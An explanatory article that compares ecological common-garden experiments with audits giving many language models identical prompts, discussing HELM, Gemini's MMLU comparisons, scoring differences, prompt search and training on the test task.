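# Comparing many language models under identical prompts: common-garden audits and their limits

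## What a common-garden audit is

A common-garden audit is a study that gives many language models the same prompts, under the same settings and the same number of times, and compares how often each model shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or refusing a harmless request. The name comes by analogy from ecology, where researchers put plants from different places into one plot, the common garden, to see which of their differences persist. The design is common in AI evaluation, but the term is not established there.

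*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a current version of the common-garden audit, which sends the same fixed, public set of prompts to models from many companies. It costs a few dollars per model or less and can be repeated whenever a new model appears. A related study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), put 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree," to 105 models, mostly eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. The models still differed in how often they gave answers that no other model gave. Of the 105 models, 27 never did, while nearly a third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it. Ecologists have worked for about a century on how much can be inferred from differences like these.

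### The experiment in ecology

A yarrow plant (a common meadow herb) from high in the mountains may be short because it inherited shortness or because it grew up in the cold. Measuring it on the mountain cannot separate the two causes, because both may be present there. The usual remedy, as Karitter, March‐Salas and colleagues (2026) state in *Garden, greenhouse, or climate chamber?*, is to grow plants of different origins in the same environment and attribute the remaining differences to their genes.

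The classic experiments of this kind took place in California. The botanist Harvey Monroe Hall began moving native plants between contrasting sites around 1921, and his group concentrated them in three gardens: one near sea level at Stanford, one at 4,500 feet at Mather, and one at 10,000 feet at Timberline in the High Sierra. Hall wanted to check two botanists' claim that lowland plants turn into alpine ones when moved uphill, according to Jens Clausen, the geneticist who took over after Hall's death. French (1989) includes Clausen's account in the memoir *Jens Christian Clausen*. The team published its results from 1940 onward, in Clausen, Keck and Hiesey's *Experimental studies on the nature of species*. The transplants changed somewhat in their new surroundings, but no lowland plant became an alpine one.

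The team used cuttings, which have the same genes as their parent, so they could test the same genes in all three gardens at once. In the best-known figure, reproduced in a Macmillan textbook, seven yarrow plants each supply three cuttings, one per elevation. The plant that grew tallest at sea level also grew tallest at the high site, but was among the shortest at the middle one. Another was tallest at the middle site and shortest at the high one. No plant was the tallest or the shortest at all three sites. Carr (2014), in *Common Garden experiment with Yarrow*, concludes that height at low elevation does not predict height further up.

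Saltz, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?*, define the two terms biologists use for this. A *reaction norm* is the set of trait values that one genotype (one set of genes) produces across a range of environments, and it can be drawn as a line on a graph. *Genotype-by-environment interaction* is present whenever the lines of at least two genotypes are not parallel. If these lines don't cross, a single garden ranks the genotypes correctly but may give the wrong size for the gap between them. If they cross, the ranking depends on the garden. Lines can also stay together through all the familiar environments and separate only in an unfamiliar one.

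A simple formula shows what a common garden achieves. Merrick, Meade and colleagues, in *Inheritance of Quantitative Traits*, write a plant's measured trait as

P = G + E + (G × E)

where G is the contribution of the genes, E that of the environment, and G × E an extra amount that belongs to the particular pairing. Subtract one plant's height from another's in the same garden, and E drops out, because both plants share it. That is the whole point of the design. The interaction does not drop out. What remains is the difference in G plus whatever this garden happens to do to this pair of plants.

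### Limits of the plant experiment

One garden tests only one environment, which is a problem in practice as well as in the algebra. Karitter and colleagues took seeds collected from a single Belgian population of rough hawkbit, a grassland herb, in 1995 and 2018, and grew 360 of their descendants across an outdoor garden, a greenhouse and a climate chamber. The 2018 line grew larger leaf rosettes than the 1995 line, but only in the greenhouse. It flowered later (the team had expected earlier), but only in the climate chamber. A team using only the outdoor garden would have found neither difference.

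It is easy to find some difference between populations in a common-garden experiment. Baughman, Agneray and colleagues (2019), in *Strong patterns of intraspecific variation and local adaptation in Great Basin plants*, reviewed 75 years of such experiments on plants of the American West. Of the 305 experiments they could score, 95.1% showed a difference in at least one trait between at least two populations. With so many chances to find a difference, knowing that populations differ is less useful than knowing which ones differ, in which traits, and by how much.

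A second difficulty is that the mother plant's environment can affect its seedlings. A mother with plenty of light and water can store more food in each seed, and its hormones and chemical marks on its DNA can affect the seedling too. Two seedlings in the same garden may therefore differ because their mothers grew in different conditions, regardless of their own genes. Biologists call these *maternal effects*. The standard precaution is to grow a "refresher" generation in shared conditions and experiment on its offspring. Karitter and colleagues compared one such generation with two and found no significant difference, which gives some support for stopping at one. *Can local adaptation research in plants inform selection of native plant materials?* surveyed 308 experiments and found that about three quarters controlled for maternal effects in some way, but only 29% included material from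 a controlled maternal environment. Statistical adjustment, for instance for seed size, was more common.

Kinship also causes problems, because most statistical tests assume that data points are independent. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods can Provide Important Insights* explains that related species break this assumption because close relatives resemble each other. Five neighbouring populations with one recent ancestor may all be short for a single reason, so it would be a mistake to count them as five confirmations.

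### From plants to language models

In an audit, a model's trained weights (the numbers set during training) take the place of the genes. The prompt and settings are the garden, and the answer is the plant that grows there. Plasticity carries over well, since the same weights produce different behaviour under different instructions, and two models may respond differently to the same change of instructions. Kinship carries over well too, since models can share base weights, training data or a developer, and one model can learn from another's outputs (distillation). *Lineage* means shared ancestry of any of these kinds, so twenty models from four lineages are fewer than twenty independent cases.

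A model is in one respect a better specimen than a plant cutting, because an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation. Nothing carries over from one question to the next, which removes the most obvious counterpart to a maternal effect. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of cultural values in three models, used 840 separate calls with no prior conversation.

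Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial system often wraps the model in parts the user cannot see, such as filters, extra tools and a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message). Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations. Models given identical prompts may therefore still run under different conditions, and the auditor cannot remove those differences.

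The analogy fails mainly because companies control the specimens. A cutting keeps its genes, but a company can alter a model without changing its name, sometimes without announcing it, or withdraw the model altogether. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They cite a test in which the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to recognise prime numbers. Scores shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Withdrawal is a routine problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) could include only thirteen of its fifteen models in a later check of whether a small change in prompt wording had mattered, because companies had already retired the other two. Parikh's census lost some of its planned answers because a few models left the catalogue before the set of prompts grew to its full size.

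The usual defence is to request an exact, dated version of each model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* does this and states that anyone who repeats the calls with random sampling turned off will get identical outputs. That claim is too confident, because one of the three version names it lists, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, has no date, and Michaelov and colleagues report that the closed providers do not offer fully repeatable generation even to users who control the sampling settings. Models with downloadable weights are much closer to the cuttings in a common-garden experiment, since anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy and run it again.

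Unlike plants in a common garden, language models can also have been trained on the test they are given. Parikh acknowledges that a public, fixed set of prompts can end up in the training data of later models.

### A running example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how readily models go along with a user's mistake. The auditor writes 40 prompts. In each one, a user states something false and asks for help that depends on it. Half of the mistakes are about arithmetic and half are about medicine. The auditor sends each prompt to each of 20 models 25 times.

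One fresh request to one model with one prompt, together with the answer that comes back, is a *trial*. The 25 trials of one model on one prompt under one condition make up a *cell*. There are 20 × 40 = 800 cells here, and 800 × 25 = 20,000 answers, a thousand from each model. (Usage varies. Parikh counts every single answer as a cell, so the 80,640 "cells" in the census design are trials in this vocabulary.)

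The *condition* is everything around the prompt that the auditor can set. It includes the system prompt, the amount of reasoning before the answer, the maximum length of the answer, any tools such as web search, the access route (the company's own service or a third party's), and sampling settings such as *temperature*. A model produces text in word fragments called tokens, and it gives each possible next token a raw score. Temperature divides those scores before the next token is chosen at random, and higher values spread the choice more widely. If the auditor leaves a setting unspecified, the request uses the company's chosen value, called the *provider default*.

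A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another language model, then decides whether each answer went along with the mistake. A program that matches words exactly is enough for one-word answers, but free text usually needs a person or a language model to read it.

The *rate* is the share of trials in which the behaviour occurs. If a model goes along with the mistake in 10 of the 25 trials in a cell, the rate for that cell is 40%. A model's rate for the whole audit is the average of the rates for its 40 cells.

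### Three claims an audit may have to support

Suppose the audit ends with model A at 18% and model B at 12%. People will want to draw at least three different conclusions from this, and some have much stronger evidence than others.

The modest conclusion is that A went along with mistakes more often than B on these 40 prompts, under this condition, according to this judge, in the week of the test. The design supports this directly if there are enough trials to rule out luck. For closed models, Michaelov and colleagues would conclude little more than this, because they think findings apply reliably only to the particular runs of the particular versions tested.

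A bolder conclusion is that A goes along with mistakes more often than B in general. Now the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Suppose the 18% and the 12% break down like this:

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 arithmetical | 6% | 14% |
| 20 medical | 30% | 10% |
| All 40 | 18% | 12% |
| If the auditor had written 35 arithmetical and 5 medical | 9% | 13.5% |

In the last row, the same two models, with the same habits, rank in the opposite order. Their reaction norms cross, with kinds of prompt in place of elevations. Here this is usually called *model-by-prompt interaction*, meaning that the difference between two models changes from one prompt to another.

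Something similar happens in real audits. Parikh gave 45 models a series of choices between two defensible options, asking either neutrally or with a tag that invites agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The tag tended to raise agreement in the older models, but in the newest it lowered agreement by as much as 32 percentage points. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh allows that "maybe?" also softens the claim itself, so the two tags may not test the same thing. Even so, the measured effect of "right?" seems much better supported than the general conclusion that newer models resist pressure to agree.

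An audit of finished models does not separately vary training data, developers' methods or other aspects of how the models were made, so it cannot establish the boldest conclusion, that the difference comes from how A was made. Parikh notes that release date varies together with a model's size, price tier and training recipe, so several causes could explain a trend across generations. Causes are even harder to identify in closed systems because parts of them are hidden. Michaelov and colleagues argue that if versions stayed fixed, researchers could compare such systems as whole commercial products, but still could not reliably infer why one behaves differently from another.

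Ecologists recognize similar limits in their own common-garden studies. *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity* (Merilä and Hendry, 2014) lists these studies among the ways to tell genetic change from plasticity, but not among the ways to show that a change was adaptive or to identify what in the environment drove it.

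## The case for identical conditions

The simplest rule for a fair comparison is to give every model the same prompts under the same settings and score all the answers the same way. Some of the best-known comparisons between models have broken this rule.

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models and compared the largest, Gemini Ultra, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate method, in which the model reasons through each question many times before the tester settles on one answer. A Google blog post set this against GPT-4's score from an ordinary "5-shot" prompt, which shows the model five solved questions and then asks the next one. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, object that this "was not a controlled comparison". Google's technical report, *Gemini*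 (2023), does contain the matched figures:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5-shot prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Reasoning, 32 samples per question | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Each row is a controlled comparison, but a different model scores higher in each. Comparing 90.04% with 86.4% mixes a difference between models with a difference between methods. The method had a larger effect on the score of the mid-sized Gemini Pro. The same report lists that model at 79.13%, with eight samples per question, beside 70% for GPT-3.5 with a 5-shot prompt. Gemini Pro scored 71.8% with a 5-shot prompt, so most of its nine-point lead came from the method.

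Microsoft published a blog post showing how increasingly sophisticated prompting raised GPT-4's MMLU score step by step. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* treats the post as a response to Gemini. A company that tries ten methods and publishes the best score will tend to beat a rival that tried one, even if the two models are equally good. A common protocol takes the choice of prompting method away from the developers. Whoever writes the protocol still makes choices, but only once for all the models, and preferably before seeing any scores.

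### Differences introduced by the tester

Independent testers can cause the same problem even when they don't want any model to win. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face reports that its public ranking of open models gave Meta's LLaMA models far lower scores than Meta's paper did. Staff ran several models through three implementations of the MMLU benchmark. The questions were the same and the text around them differed only in details, such as whether the word "Question:" came first, but the scoring differed more. One implementation had the model write a letter from A to D, another compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters, and the third compared the probabilities of the four answers written out in full.

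| Model | Model writes a letter | Probabilities of letters | Probabilities of full answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The third method lowers LLaMA-65B's score by about 15 points, raises GPT-NeoX-20B's by at least 7, and puts Falcon-40B in first place. No fixed correction could therefore convert one method's scores into another's. Giving models the same test means using the same scoring code as well as the same questions.

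Giving every model the same prompts also lets each prompt serve as its own control. Some prompts elicit a behaviour much more strongly than others. When two models get the same prompt, that effect cancels in the difference between their rates, just as the effect of a shared garden does when comparing two plants. In the running example, an auditor who gave model A only the medical prompts and model B only the arithmetical ones would report 30% for A and 14% for B. Swapping the two sets would give 6% for A and 10% for B. Neither result would isolate the difference between the models, because the effect of the prompts would remain in both. Shared prompts usually also make the estimated difference more precise for the same number of trials.

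### HELM

The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), the best-known attempt at a common protocol, in November 2022. It was meant to fix uneven testing. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) reports that developers of the major models had used 405 datasets between them, yet the original papers on Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no test in common. HELM had 16 core "scenarios", which the accompanying paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), defines as combinations of task, domain and language. Earlier work had tested the models on an average of 17.9% of these scenarios, and HELM raised that to 96.0%. It covered 30 models from 12 organisations in 17 million calls, which cost $38,000 for the commercial models and took almost 20,000 GPU hours for the open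 ones.

Bommasani and colleagues gave all 30 models the same simple prompts with a few solved examples. They wanted to measure the language model, so they held constant the technique for getting it to do the task. Their results showed that the prompting strategy had a large effect and that the best strategy varied from model to model. They took this as an argument for standardisation, because if prompting matters that much, a comparison that uses different prompts cannot separate the model's contribution from the prompt's. That is a valid reason to standardise, but someone who wants to know what each model can do at its best could use the same finding to argue against standardisation.

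Mai and Liang later used HELM to re-run MMLU on 25 models and compared the results with the developers' published scores. All eight closed models scored lower than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher. Some rankings reversed. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, by 0.9 points in the published scores but trailed it by 4.3 points in the HELM results.

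The pattern could mean that the closed companies had inflated their scores, or that HELM's plain prompts suited the closed models worse. Mai and Liang had to make exceptions for Claude. Anthropic's service rejected Claude 2 prompts that did not follow its dialogue format. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences where HELM required one letter, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." These figures can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

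HELM is no longer being actively expanded; it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### Re-running Gemini against its rivals

Within weeks of the Gemini launch, Akter, Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison outside Google in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023). Gemini Ultra was not yet public, so they tested Gemini Pro against GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral on ten datasets, sending all the queries between December 11 and 22. They aimed to use "exactly the same prompts and evaluation protocol" for every model. On MMLU with a 5-shot prompt, Gemini Pro scored 65.22% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 67.75%, whereas Google had reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro and 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini Pro also scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the other English-language tasks.

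They still had to make a number of adjustments along the way:

- On a set of reasoning tasks, the standard scoring program looked for the words "So the answer is". Some models gave correct answers without that phrase, so for multiple-choice questions the team took the last word of the reply.
- For mathematics problems they took the last number in the reply, for a similar reason.
- They stripped formatting and surrounding prose from computer code before running it.
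- They switched off Gemini's adjustable safety filters. With the filters on, Gemini Pro responded to only 28% of the MMLU questions on human sexuality.
- For tasks on websites they used each provider's suggested sampling settings, so Gemini ran at temperature 0.9 and the GPT models at 1.0.

The scoring changes applied to every model, so they fit the spirit of a uniform protocol, but in the last two items the team treated the models differently or accepted different settings. Akter and colleagues disclosed these choices and warned that further prompt engineering could change the results significantly. Their study is good evidence that Google's narrow lead for Gemini Pro over GPT-3.5 depended on the conditions. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was the better model, since another reasonable prompt could easily change a gap of two or three points.

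### A protocol from start to finish

Suppose the auditor in the running example wants to do all of this properly, with 40 prompts, 20 models and 25 trials of each prompt on each model.

Before any model sees a prompt, the auditor writes down the final wording of all 40 prompts and the scoring rule. A model might, for example, correct the user's mistake and then do the task as if the mistake were true. The auditor has to decide whether that counts as going along with the mistake, and deciding after seeing the results could bias the choice, even unintentionally, towards the more interesting result. A small pilot on other prompts will reveal most such cases. Parikh froze the census prompts before collecting data and used mechanical rules to discard unusable replies, such as those that broke off in the middle of reasoning.

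The auditor next fixes every setting the provider allows and records the rest, including every provider default. A provider may not apply a requested setting. When Parikh asked for temperature 0, which should remove nearly all variation between repeated answers, 47 of 105 routes returned answers about as varied as before. Length limits also need thought, because a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it answers.

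Each trial then gets a fresh conversation, with any memory feature off. If trials shared a conversation, the model's input would include its earlier answers, and it might repeat them. In that case, 25 trials would provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

The order of requests matters because a provider may change something during an audit. If the auditor runs all of model A's trials in March and all of model B's in April, the effect of a change in between will look like a difference between the models. It is better to send one trial of every prompt to every model, in shuffled order, before starting the second round. A change partway through then shows up as a difference between early and late rounds. If an audit does stretch over months, the auditor can at least check for drift. Parikh compared July answers with September and October answers from 41 models,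 using a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero when they match. The average distance was 0.031 bits per prompt, against 0.028 between two random halves of the same answers. This suggests little drift across the models as a group, but the average could hide a change in a single model.

The auditor logs the exact version name, date and host for each trial as it runs, and keeps the failures, including refusals, empty replies, answers cut off by the length limit, and answers the provider blocks. How the auditor treats failures can decide which model ranks first. In the translation test by Akter and colleagues, Gemini Pro averaged 21.68 points over 20 languages and GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 40.00, but Gemini Pro had blocked more than half of its responses in 12 of those languages. On the other eight, Gemini Pro scored 53.31 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 52.43. The first comparison is more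 useful to somebody choosing a translation service for all 20 languages, and the second better measures how well the model translates when it answers. A report that gave only one of them, without the failure counts, would mislead readers who needed the other.

Finally, the auditor releases the prompts, the code and every raw answer. Other people can then apply a different scoring rule without paying for new trials, and recompute the published rates even after a company has withdrawn the model. A fixed public protocol also lets them change one thing at a time. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reused 31 of the census prompts and replaced only the clause specifying the answer format. Differences from the plain version are therefore much easier to trace to the format than they would be with new questions.

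### Twenty-five models playing games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, studied more complicated behaviour by putting 25 models from seven developers through 38 games from economics under a largely uniform protocol. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Most games last ten rounds. Affonso counts each complete game as one trial, so the 51,906 trials contain 826,990 individual decisions.

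Each prompt gave the rules and the history of earlier rounds, then asked for a move. There was no system prompt, and the temperature was 1.0 throughout. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the options, so that words like "cooperate" could not influence the choice. The program picked the letters at random for each game and shuffled their order in each round. The token limit was not equal, which was sensible, since models that reason before answering had 16,384 tokens and the others had 4,096.

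The models scored similarly in coordination games, where players mostly gain by making compatible choices. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06. Cooperation rates in games like the prisoner's dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The published rates imply a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, roughly eight times as large.

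However, the models were not all tested under the same conditions. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against each other, themselves and simple programs such as "always cooperate", with five trials per cell. The other nine, including the most expensive, played only against the programs, with one trial per cell. The two extremes come from different designs, because GPT-5 Nano was in the larger group and Claude Opus 4.6 was in the smaller. The range is 1.5% to 56.8% within the larger group and 23.0% to 71.5% within the smaller.

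A model's cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Based on the published counts, its opponents had cooperated in about 72% of the preceding rounds, while GPT-5 Nano's had cooperated in about 31%. If Opus had faced GPT-5 Nano's mix of opposing moves and responded in the same way, its cooperation rate in those rounds would have fallen from about 68% to about 32%. GPT-5 Nano partly caused that mix itself, because several of the opposing programs punish defection. In repeated games, even a uniform protocol stops producing identical prompts after the first round, because each model's moves become part of what it reads next.

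The two models still differ despite this problem. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated, so more cooperative opponents would barely have raised its rate. In the first round, before there was any history, Opus cooperated every time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4% of the time. The first round is not perfectly matched either, because the prisoner's dilemma has more programs than most other games, which tilts the smaller group's average towards that game. The evidence for a large gap is much stronger than the evidence for the 48-fold ratio in the paper's abstract.

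The number of trials per model also varies widely, from 304 for Gemini 3 Pro to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two designs as Affonso describes them should have produced about 57,900 trials, some 6,000 more than the dataset contains. Under 1% of answers were excluded as unreadable, too few to explain the difference.

Under these prompts, the models played alike in coordination games and very differently in cooperation games. Affonso planned variants with cover stories and stated goals but did not run them at scale, and it is still unclear whether the same models would cooperate in an ordinary business negotiation. Cooperation rates varied predictably by developer, but the study's design cannot isolate the cause.

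### The cheap extreme

Affonso spent $1,950, or $78 per model on average. The July 2026 version of the One-Word Census cost about a dollar per model. Parikh sent 31 prompts to 44 models, four times each, in fresh conversations with no system prompt. Of the 5,456 requests, 5,439 produced a usable answer. When the prompt was to pick any word, 41% of the answers were "serendipity".

Parikh scores each model by *surprisal*, which measures how unusual its answers are among those of all the other models:

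surprisal of an answer = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match it)

An answer that matches half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, one that matches a quarter scores 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit. A small adjustment to the counts keeps an answer that no other model gave from scoring infinity. A model's score is the average over all its answers. In the July version, scores ranged from 1.05 bits for Claude Sonnet 5 to 3.21 for Hermes 4 70B, so a typical Hermes answer was less than a quarter as common among the other models' answers as a typical Sonnet answer.

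The test is cheap enough to repeat, and its results have been fairly stable. After Parikh expanded the census to its current size, the new ranking of the original 44 models correlated at 0.89 with the old one. Differences between neighbouring places in the ranking mean little, as Parikh acknowledges, because the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Surprisal also depends on which other models are in the audit, even though the prompts never change. To measure this effect, Parikh rescored every model after removing its relatives from the comparison. The overall ranking barely moved (a correlation of 0.993), but GPT-5.6 Sol, which has many relatives in the census, rose from 25th place to 17th. A rate such as "went along with the mistake in 18% of trials" does not depend on which other models are included.

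The census covers one-word answers to short English prompts under each provider's default reasoning setting. It does not measure tone, style or behaviour in longer conversations. Parikh also compares the models with people, using American norms in which participants listed as many members of a category as they could. In the 105-model version, the most common answer accounts for 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of the people's first responses. Parikh does not treat this as a matched experiment because the people and the models had different tasks.

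## The case for fitting the conditions to each model

Some models are trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions, and others mostly on web pages. A model of the second kind may have learned the answer to a question and still not reply with the right letter, because few of its training examples used that format. If an auditor gives both kinds of model the same prompt, the scores will partly reflect how well the prompt suits each model. People who favour fitted conditions want to hold the task constant, even if that means giving the models different prompts.

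Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much the format can matter. They gave the same questions in two formats to base models (models trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants) from before and after November 2023. In the "cloze" format, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the program takes the option that the model rates as the most likely continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four options and the model picks one.

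| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC (school-level questions) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

These gaps are already adjusted for the compute used to train each model. Either format, used throughout, gives every model the same test. But an auditor using one would report that newer models do no better than older ones trained with the same compute, while an auditor using the other would report that they do much better.

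Fitting the conditions to each model can mean using the settings its developer recommends, searching equally hard for a good prompt for every model, or training every model on the same kind of task before the test.

### The developer's recommended settings

Following the developer's advice takes the least work. The developer knows which prompt format the model was trained on and which sampling settings suit it, and a tester who gets these wrong may impair the model's performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a misconfigured chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) can change behaviour in ways that average scores don't reveal. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes the American and British ones, suggests running a few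 questions first and investigating any large discrepancy from the developer's published scores.

The developers' advice is a weaker basis for comparing models. Developers have an interest in the result, and some put much more work into their recommendations than others. An auditor who follows each developer's advice is therefore comparing the advice as well as the models.

### An equal search budget

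The tester could instead look for a good prompt for each model. Defenders of uniform conditions object that this brings back the problem of unequal effort, because a tester who knows model A well, or hopes it wins, will probably try more prompts on it.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each one's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten prompts will then score about 3 points above the average prompt. A tester who tries ten prompts on A and one on B can expect to report a false 3-point lead for A, and a reader who sees only the two final prompts can't detect the error.

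The usual reply is to declare the search budget in advance, give every model the same search method and number of attempts, and publish a record of all the attempts. The tester also has to search on different questions from those used for the final result, because some of a winning prompt's lead is luck with the particular questions and disappears on new ones. The International Network calls the failure to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score.

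*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. It compared HELM's plain prompt with four alternatives, using six models and seven of HELM's benchmarks. One alternative put the same instruction into a different template, and another also included an instruction to reason step by step. The other two came from automatic searches, one of which tried 16 sets of worked examples and the other 13 combinations of instructions and examples. Neither search used the test questions, and HELM's own code scored everything.

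Scores rose by about 6 points on average when each model got its best prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the reversals look like this:

| Benchmark | Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini | 34.0% | 34.7% |
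| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.6% |

The margins of error are roughly 2 to 3 points either way, so GPT-4o's lead on GSM8K is reliable. Claude's lead on the medical calculations is too small to be meaningful, but the disappearance of its 13-point deficit is meaningful.

Telling the models to reason produced almost all of the average gain. It raised the average from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the automatic searches reached only 66.3%. OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only reasoning model of the six, gained least. The plain prompt seems to have handicapped the other five by leaving out something o3 Mini does anyway. This is a good argument against the plain prompt, but not for fitting prompts to each model, since a single better prompt would have produced nearly all of the improvement.

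An equal budget also doesn't guarantee an equal benefit. On MMLU-Pro, the search over instructions and examples lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5% but raised the much smaller Qwen3 4B's from 44.9% to 68.6%. Only 35 MMLU-Pro questions were available for choosing between candidate prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 8 points, so the search may have been choosing largely by luck. The searches never used the test questions, but the "best prompt" figures take whichever of the five methods scored highest on the test itself. Separate data should prevent this kind of selection, although with five candidates it probably inflates the scores only a little.

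Searching takes a lot of prompts and trials for a small audit. In the running example, the International Network's percentages would leave only 8 to 12 of the 40 prompts for the reported result. Trying 16 system prompts on 28 tuning prompts, five times each, would take 2,240 trials per model, while the whole original audit needed 1,000. According to the guidance, the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, and an auditor in this position would do better to write more prompts.

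### Equal preparation

No prompt can fully make up for a difference in training. *Training on the test data* means that a model was trained on the actual questions, which everyone regards as cheating or at least an error. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues study *training on the test task*, their term for using knowledge of the kind of test to shape a model's training, and they don't consider it malpractice.

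A developer can prepare a model for a test indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses it to filter a pool of billions. Even the top-ranked documents resemble the questions only moderately, but a model trained on data filtered this way would still be better prepared for the test than one trained without the filtering.

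Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose to correct for this by giving every model the same extra training before the test. They used 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same training compute. They chose that date because technical reports from about then begin to mention practices such as mixing instructions and answers into pretraining. Moving it by a few months made no important difference.

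Next they fine-tuned (trained further) all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| | Lead of newer models before | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither of the remaining leads is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

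After fine-tuning, accuracy still rose with pretraining compute, and more regularly than before, so heavy fine-tuning had not simply made all the models score alike. The team also deliberately reproduced the gap between old and new models by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the untouched originals. The resulting gaps were 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to those between old and new models. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced each gap to 0.6 points. Training on the MMLU data also reduced the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice tests too, to 1.4 and 0.9 points. This suggests that the models were mainly learning how to take multiple-choice tests.

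The same thing happened to differences between model families. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5, whose pretraining included instruction data, was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance level. Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the test. After equal fine-tuning, the three families followed nearly the same curve of score against training compute. That comparison matters for judging a developer's methods, but a customer choosing between finished models has no reason to ignore that one is better prepared.

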